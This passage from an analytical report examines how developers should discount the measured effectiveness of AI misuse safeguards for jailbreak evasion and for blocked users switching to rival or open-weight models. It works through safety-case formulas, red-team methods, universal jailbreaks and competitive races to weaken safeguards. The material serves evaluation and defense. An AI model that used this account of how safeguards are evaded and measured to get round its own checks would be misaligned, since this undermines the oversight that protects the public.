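Counting the published cases that involve several models would not give a rate either. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they notice a second model only when a user happens to reveal it. Nobody knows how many cases there are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that criminal uses of AI content, such as scams and blackmail, are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

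### How to measure a switching rate

No published study seems to have measured how often people refused by one model get the same help elsewhere. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), one of the closest studies, 480 people judged different ways a model could respond to a request. They preferred full answers to refusals whether the motive behind the request was harmless or malicious. The study did not measure what they would do after a refusal.

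A different experiment could estimate s·r directly. Researchers could give 200 volunteers a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one, and let them use any other tools they like. One group of 100 would get a model that helps with the task, and the other 100 would get a model that always refuses. Suppose 80 people in the first group finish with the model's help, and 50 in the second group finish some other way. The refusals stopped all use of the model for the task, so L is 100 percent. But only 30 fewer people finished in the second group, so the net effect is 30/80, or 37.5 percent, and s·r is 50/80, or 0.625. Recording which tools people tried after a refusal would help separate s from r.

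But volunteers may behave differently from criminals. They have no reason to fear the police, and many would give up sooner than someone who badly wanted to cause harm.

To see whether blocked users go elsewhere, researchers could check whether visits to rival models, downloads of open-weight models without refusals, and forum posts about alternatives rise soon after a developer tightens a safeguard. This would work best if the developer introduced the change in some countries before others, although users could contaminate the comparison by using a VPN to get around it. Download counts are also only a rough guide, because people can download a model without using it or share one copy with a whole group.

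Two companies could learn more by comparing records to see how many accounts refused by one made a similar request to the other within a week, using coded identifiers to protect users' privacy. They would miss people who used different contact details or switched to a model on their own computer, so the result would be a lower bound on s.

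## Discounting safeguard effectiveness in a safety case

AI developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone knows how many blocked users will go elsewhere. They can justify the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help beginners cause large-scale harm. Its method estimates risk from a test of the assistant's safeguards. The method covers evasion thoroughly, but an analyst has to extend it to account for substitution.

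### From red-team effort to risk

Experts on the threat first write harmful requests that represent the path to harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards, then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

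The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty to their scores, because actual bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The results are in units of time because Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who will each spend a limited time on an attempt. The more of that time novices spend evading safeguards, the less progress they make before giving up. The expected harm in a year is

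R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer needs three versions of p(t): p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with them. Experts estimate the first two, and the red team's results give the third:

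p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. The equation means that novices reach the same chance of success as before, but later.

The uplift, or extra risk from making the assistant available, is R_post − R_none. The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, which looks like a misprint for p_none, given the definitions.

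Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, half lasting 30 days and half lasting 90, and that the chance of success grows in proportion to the time spent. Novices make two requests a day, and evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, so the safeguards double the time the work takes.

| | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 3% | 0.4 |
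| Assistant without safeguards | 3% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.6 |

The safeguards halve the novices' chance of success, but they reduce the uplift by 75 percent, from 0.8 successful attacks a year to 0.2. The formula as printed would give an uplift of 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevents attacks.

### What the calculation holds fixed

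Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this calculation. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of the assumptions are static in this report's sense.

One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. An assistant that makes attacks easier could also persuade more people to try. If attempts rose from 20 to 30 a year after the developer released the safeguarded assistant, the expected number of successes would be 0.9 a year instead of 0.6, and the uplift would be 0.5 instead of 0.2.

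The other is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer. If evasion took two days per request instead of half a day, a novice with 30 days would get through only six days' worth of work. Expected successes would fall to 0.24 a year, fewer than with no assistant. That could happen only if novices kept struggling with the assistant when they would do better without it. The analyst should therefore set the chance of success no lower than p_none.

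Suppose another company publishes an open-weight model that doubles novices' chances without the assistant, to 2 percent after 30 days and 6 percent after 90. Novices who use it do better than those who struggle with the assistant's safeguards, so they switch, and expected successes rise from 0.6 a year to 0.8. The assistant's uplift falls from 0.2 to zero because novices would have the open-weight model anyway, which makes it easier to argue that the assistant is safe. But the safeguards now prevent only 0.4 successful attacks a year instead of 0.6, so it is harder to argue that they do much good.

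The red team can use other AI models, but only to help get answers out of the assistant being tested. If novices can get part of the help they need from a rival model, the team's curves don't show it.

### Allowing for change after release

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the red team keeps testing the safeguards after release, so the risk estimate doesn't rest on a single round of tests. The team has months to look for weaknesses and money to buy jailbreaks (methods for getting past safeguards) on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, to stand in for however long a developer expects to need.

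They used a simulation to check whether a month would be enough. Novices begin attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears, which makes the assistant as helpful as it would be without safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and move faster from then on. With the example values, the yearly rate of harm took three months to cross the threshold, because attacks take a long time to complete.

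A one-month response would therefore arrive in time if the developer noticed the jailbreak soon enough, but not if noticing took ten weeks. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts. A month is far too slow for threats that take only a few days or a few requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

Continuous testing detects evasion well, but it can miss substitution completely. A new open-weight model doesn't change how long it takes to evade the assistant's safeguards, so the red team's results would stay the same. The experts who estimate p_none would have to notice the new model and revise their figure.

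### Why the discount depends on the claim

A developer has to discount the measured effectiveness of its safeguards for evasion, whether it claims that its model adds little risk or that its safeguards reduce harm in the world. The second claim also requires a discount for users who leave for other models that exist anyway.

Suppose people would use a model to do 100 units of harm a year if it had no safeguards. Tests suggest that the safeguards prevent 95 percent of this harm. Users then learn to evade them, and 80 percent of the measured effectiveness remains, so the local effect is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent. This 80 percent is a share of the measured reduction, whereas D in Bono's model applies to each unit of defense. Half of the people the safeguards stop go elsewhere and do half as much harm there, so s and r are both 0.5. The net effect is 0.76 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 57 percent.

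If the model didn't exist, and its users went elsewhere at the same rate, they would do 25 units of harm. That gives three situations to compare:

| Situation | Harm through this model | Harm through alternatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't exist | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| The model has no safeguards | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The model has safeguards | 24 | 19 | 43 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 75 units of harm to the world, and with them it adds 18. This 76 percent reduction equals the local effect, as it would for any values of s and r. The model does not add the 19 units of harm that blocked people do through alternatives, because they could have used those alternatives anyway. But total harm falls by only 57 percent, from 100 units to 43, and anyone who claims that the safeguards make the world safer has to use that figure.

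In general, if H is the harm the model would allow without safeguards, the safeguarded model adds

H(1 − L)(1 − s·r)

and the safeguards reduce total harm by H·L(1 − s·r). A developer who has no good evidence about s and r can set both to zero in the first formula. This counts all the harm done through the model, 24 units here, as harm it adds, which is a cautious upper limit.

The discount looks larger when measured by the harm that remains. Effectiveness falls by two-fifths, from 95 percent to 57, but the remaining harm rises more than eightfold, from 5 units to 43. A risk threshold applies to the remaining harm, so a safeguard that seemed to keep harm well below a threshold of 20 units allows more than twice that amount. Evasion alone raises the harm done through the model from 5 units to 24.

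Some attackers who turn to another model still count toward the harm the original model adds. They include anyone who splits a task between the two models, and anyone who switches to a model that would have been weaker without training on the original model's outputs.

### Choosing what to compare with

The answer also depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes absolute risk, which is the total amount, from marginal risk, which is the difference from some baseline. That baseline could be a world without AI models, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one.

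The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) draws a similar contrast between marginal risk and standards fixed at a point in time. In the example with novices, the assistant added nothing once the open-weight model was available. But compared with the tools novices had before either model, expected successes had doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. Updating the baseline as new tools reach the market hides that increase, although comparing risk with a fixed baseline doesn't identify who caused it.

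A developer can avoid the problem by reporting both overall and marginal risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses both.

### Applying the discount step by step

The developer should first write down the claim, including the kind of harm, the users, the period and the baseline. "Our safeguards are 95 percent effective" is too vague, because it could refer to requests blocked, attacks prevented or harm avoided.

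The next step is to list what a blocked user could do instead and estimate how much each alternative would help. Developers often lack this information. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include tests of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. A volunteer experiment like the one outlined earlier would provide some of this information.

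The developer then sets ranges for retention, s and r. They can estimate retention by testing the safeguards again some months after release. If retention is likely to keep falling, they should use its average over the period of the claim. But they should not discount for evasion twice. If the red team had more skill, time or information than attackers will have, the measured figure may already be low enough.

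No one has measured how many blocked users switch models, so the range for s has to be wide. Suppose the developer in the example thinks that retention is between 0.6 and 0.95, s between 0.2 and 0.8, and r between 0.3 and 1. Changing one value at a time shows which matters most for each claim:

| Value changed | Reduction in total harm | Harm the model adds (units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 18 |
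| Retention = 0.6 | 43% | 32 |
| Retention = 0.95 | 68% | 7 |
| s = 0.2 | 68% | 22 |
| s = 0.8 | 46% | 14 |
| r = 0.3 | 65% | 20 |
| r = 1 | 38% | 12 |

Low retention weakens both the claim that the safeguards reduce total harm and the claim that the model adds little. High values of s and r weaken the first claim but strengthen the second, so a developer who makes both claims can't use the same values of s and r as conservative estimates for both.

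The developer can also work backwards from a threshold. If the model may add no more than 20 units, and s and r are both 0.5, then retention must be at least 77 percent. The central estimate of 80 percent passes narrowly, so money is better spent on repeating the red-team tests than on studying where blocked users go. For the claim about total harm, r has the largest effect in the table, so studying where blocked users go would be more useful.

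The safety case should also state in advance which observations would void it, such as a universal jailbreak that takes little effort or an open-weight model that can do the same dangerous task. AISI retests models after significant changes to a system, such as adding web search or user fine-tuning, and when outsiders discover new ways around safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that parts of an attack that don't involve AI may become easier, which would raise the harm from a model even if its safeguards stayed as strong.

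An observation can also show that a safeguard was never fully in place. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a separate claim that safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. An eleven-month gap for one group of users would contradict that claim, though it doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

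Finally, the developer sets a review date, in case none of these observations occurs or nobody notices one. The date should come before the assumptions are likely to fail. If open-weight models are about four months behind on the dangerous task, a review after three months would be reasonable, but an annual review could leave the safety case out of date for most of the year.

### How other methods handle adaptation

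Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks for SaferAI. They separately estimate how many people attack, how often each one does, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage it causes. Experts, or AI models playing experts, judged how each figure would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of hacking ability. The result is a distribution of yearly economic damage.

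This method lets the number of attempts rise as AI improves, so it avoids the first static assumption in the misuse safety case. The estimates suggest that this matters, since all four factors contributed to the increase in risk across the nine models. But the number of attempts depends on AI capability, and the calculation doesn't include how attackers respond to a particular safeguard. Murray and colleagues describe the links from test scores to risk as "static, forward-looking mappings". Analysts can update the estimate by entering a new score, but to include a safeguard they would have to judge separately how attackers would react to it.

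The baseline also differs in assuming that attackers make little or no use of AI, so the method estimates what AI in general adds to cybercrime. To estimate what its own model adds, a developer would need a baseline in which attackers use the other models already available.

Google DeepMind's approach relies more on testing the safety case than on calculating a risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer identify the key assumptions in its safety case and have a red team look for situations where they fail. Because real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team, the red team gets advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them to attack. The developer also repeats the assessment periodically, since new kinds of attack may appear quickly.

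This also discounts for evasion, because the developer makes the test harder instead of lowering the result afterwards. It doesn't give a value for retention, because nobody knows how much extra attacker effort a given advantage is equivalent to. Substitution matters earlier, when deciding which abilities are dangerous. Shah and colleagues define a dangerous level of ability as one that would significantly help someone cause severe harm "relative to existing tools", so a model that offers no more than its rivals might not count as dangerous.

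Shah and colleagues also mention a static assumption that is easy to overlook. A developer that suspects misuse could switch the user to a weaker model and keep collecting evidence, but this works only if malicious users don't react to the switch. Bank customers reacted to a comparable measure. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting them across days or banks, and the authorities later made that a crime.

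AISI's guidance is closest to the misuse safety case, which some AISI staff helped write. AISI's published principles and template for evaluating safeguards rely on tests before and after release. AISI expects new evasion methods to emerge during deployment and more people to try them, so it favors a continuous signal, such as a program that pays outsiders for jailbreaks.

| Method | Evasion | Substitution |
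|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Continuous testing and a deadline for responding | Only through the estimate of success without the assistant |
| Murray and colleagues | Not a separate term in the calculation | Attackers can become more numerous or active, but don't respond to a safeguard |
| Shah and colleagues | Extra advantages for the red team, periodic reassessment | Through thresholds set relative to existing tools |
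| AISI | Tests before and after release, repeated after major changes | Through revising the assumptions as other routes to harm get easier |

Analysts can combine these methods by using the time curves from the misuse safety case, letting the number of attempts vary as SaferAI does, and giving the red team the advantages Google DeepMind recommends. They would still need their own values for s and r to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents overall.

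### Does the discount give false precision?

An obvious objection is that the developer is making up the numbers. Nobody knows whether retention is 80 percent or whether half of blocked users go elsewhere, and 57 percent could be mistaken for a measurement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Developers also have little practice at this kind of analysis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies, and the median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17 percent.

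But leaving out the discount also relies on made-up numbers. A developer who reports 95 percent as the reduction in harm assumes that retention is 100 percent and s is zero, and those values are less plausible than most others. Murray and colleagues also point out that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

In their study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of the attack models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than over the probability that an attack succeeds. Substitution mostly affects quantities, which suggests that a developer's range for s will be wide even after consulting experts. The AI models playing experts gave less uncertain estimates than the humans, so relying on them could make the range too narrow.

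The objection is strong against a single figure, but weaker against a range or a break-even value. The safeguards in the example reduce total harm by 11 percent with all three values at their worst and by 85 percent with all three at their best. If a decision requires a reduction of at least 40 percent, the developer should say that it hasn't shown the safeguards achieve it.

### Does caution add up to exaggeration?

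A developer who makes a cautious choice at every step can end up with a risk estimate that is far too high. Clymer and colleagues make several such choices. Their testers are more skilled than the average novice, can attempt the easiest requests first, and learn how well each answer scored. An analyst who also assumes low retention and high substitution may count the same concern about attackers several times.

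The 11 percent in the example shows how quickly this happens. If each of the three values independently had a one in ten chance of being that bad, the chance of all three being that bad would be one in a thousand. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. People may also start to ignore a method that always gives alarming results.

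A better approach is to use realistic ranges at each step and be cautious once, at the end. The developer can draw retention, s and r at random from their ranges thousands of times, calculate the harm each time, and compare a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th, with the threshold. The draws should reflect any correlation between the values. For example, someone determined enough to spend weeks on jailbreaks is probably also willing to try another model, so low retention and high substitution may tend to coincide.

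### Could developers use substitution as an excuse?

If blocked users can easily go elsewhere, a developer might argue that its safeguards achieve little and that it can safely weaken them. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these already referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could do so only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

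Williams and colleagues find this reasoning unusual outside AI. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The argument also requires a high value of s. Misuse risk would stay the same only if malicious users knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Some people may use a famous model only because they have heard of it. If its developer weakens the safeguards, those people get help they would not have found elsewhere. Companies also know little about how capable or well protected their competitors' models are.

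The argument can be correct for each company and still cause harm if all of them act on it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models. People would use each model to do 20 units of harm if it had no safeguards, and each company's safeguards stop 80 percent of that. When all five models have safeguards, blocked users have only poor alternatives, and s·r is 0.25. Once any model is unprotected, most blocked users switch to it, and s·r rises to 0.8.

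| Companies with safeguards | Total harm (units) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 87 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 2 | 94 |
| 1 | 97 |
| 0 | 100 |

The first company to drop its safeguards more than doubles the harm. After that, each of the others can truthfully say that dropping its own would add only about 3 units. Williams and colleagues describe both a race to the bottom, in which one company's decision leads the rest to follow, and a gradual rise in risk through steps that each seem acceptable.

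A company might still be legally liable even if its safeguards would not have prevented the harm. Suppose a worker became ill after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two was enough to cause the illness. Each mine could argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because exposure in the other four was enough, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five responsible.

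The same table, read from the bottom up, shows why common minimum standards help. A company that adds safeguards when nobody else has them prevents only 3 units of harm, or 16 percent of the harm people would do with its model. If all five add them, total harm falls by 60 percent. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but s·r is lower for every company in the second because blocked users no longer have an equally good model to switch to. A high substitution rate is therefore a reason for developers to agree on standards, but it doesn't justify any of them doing less.

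Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the problem similarly. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds commitments that apply if Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement the recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

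Such standards would have to cover every model that blocked users could turn to, since one exception among the five companies would undo most of the benefit. They can't restrict models that people have already downloaded, so they would reduce s most for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.
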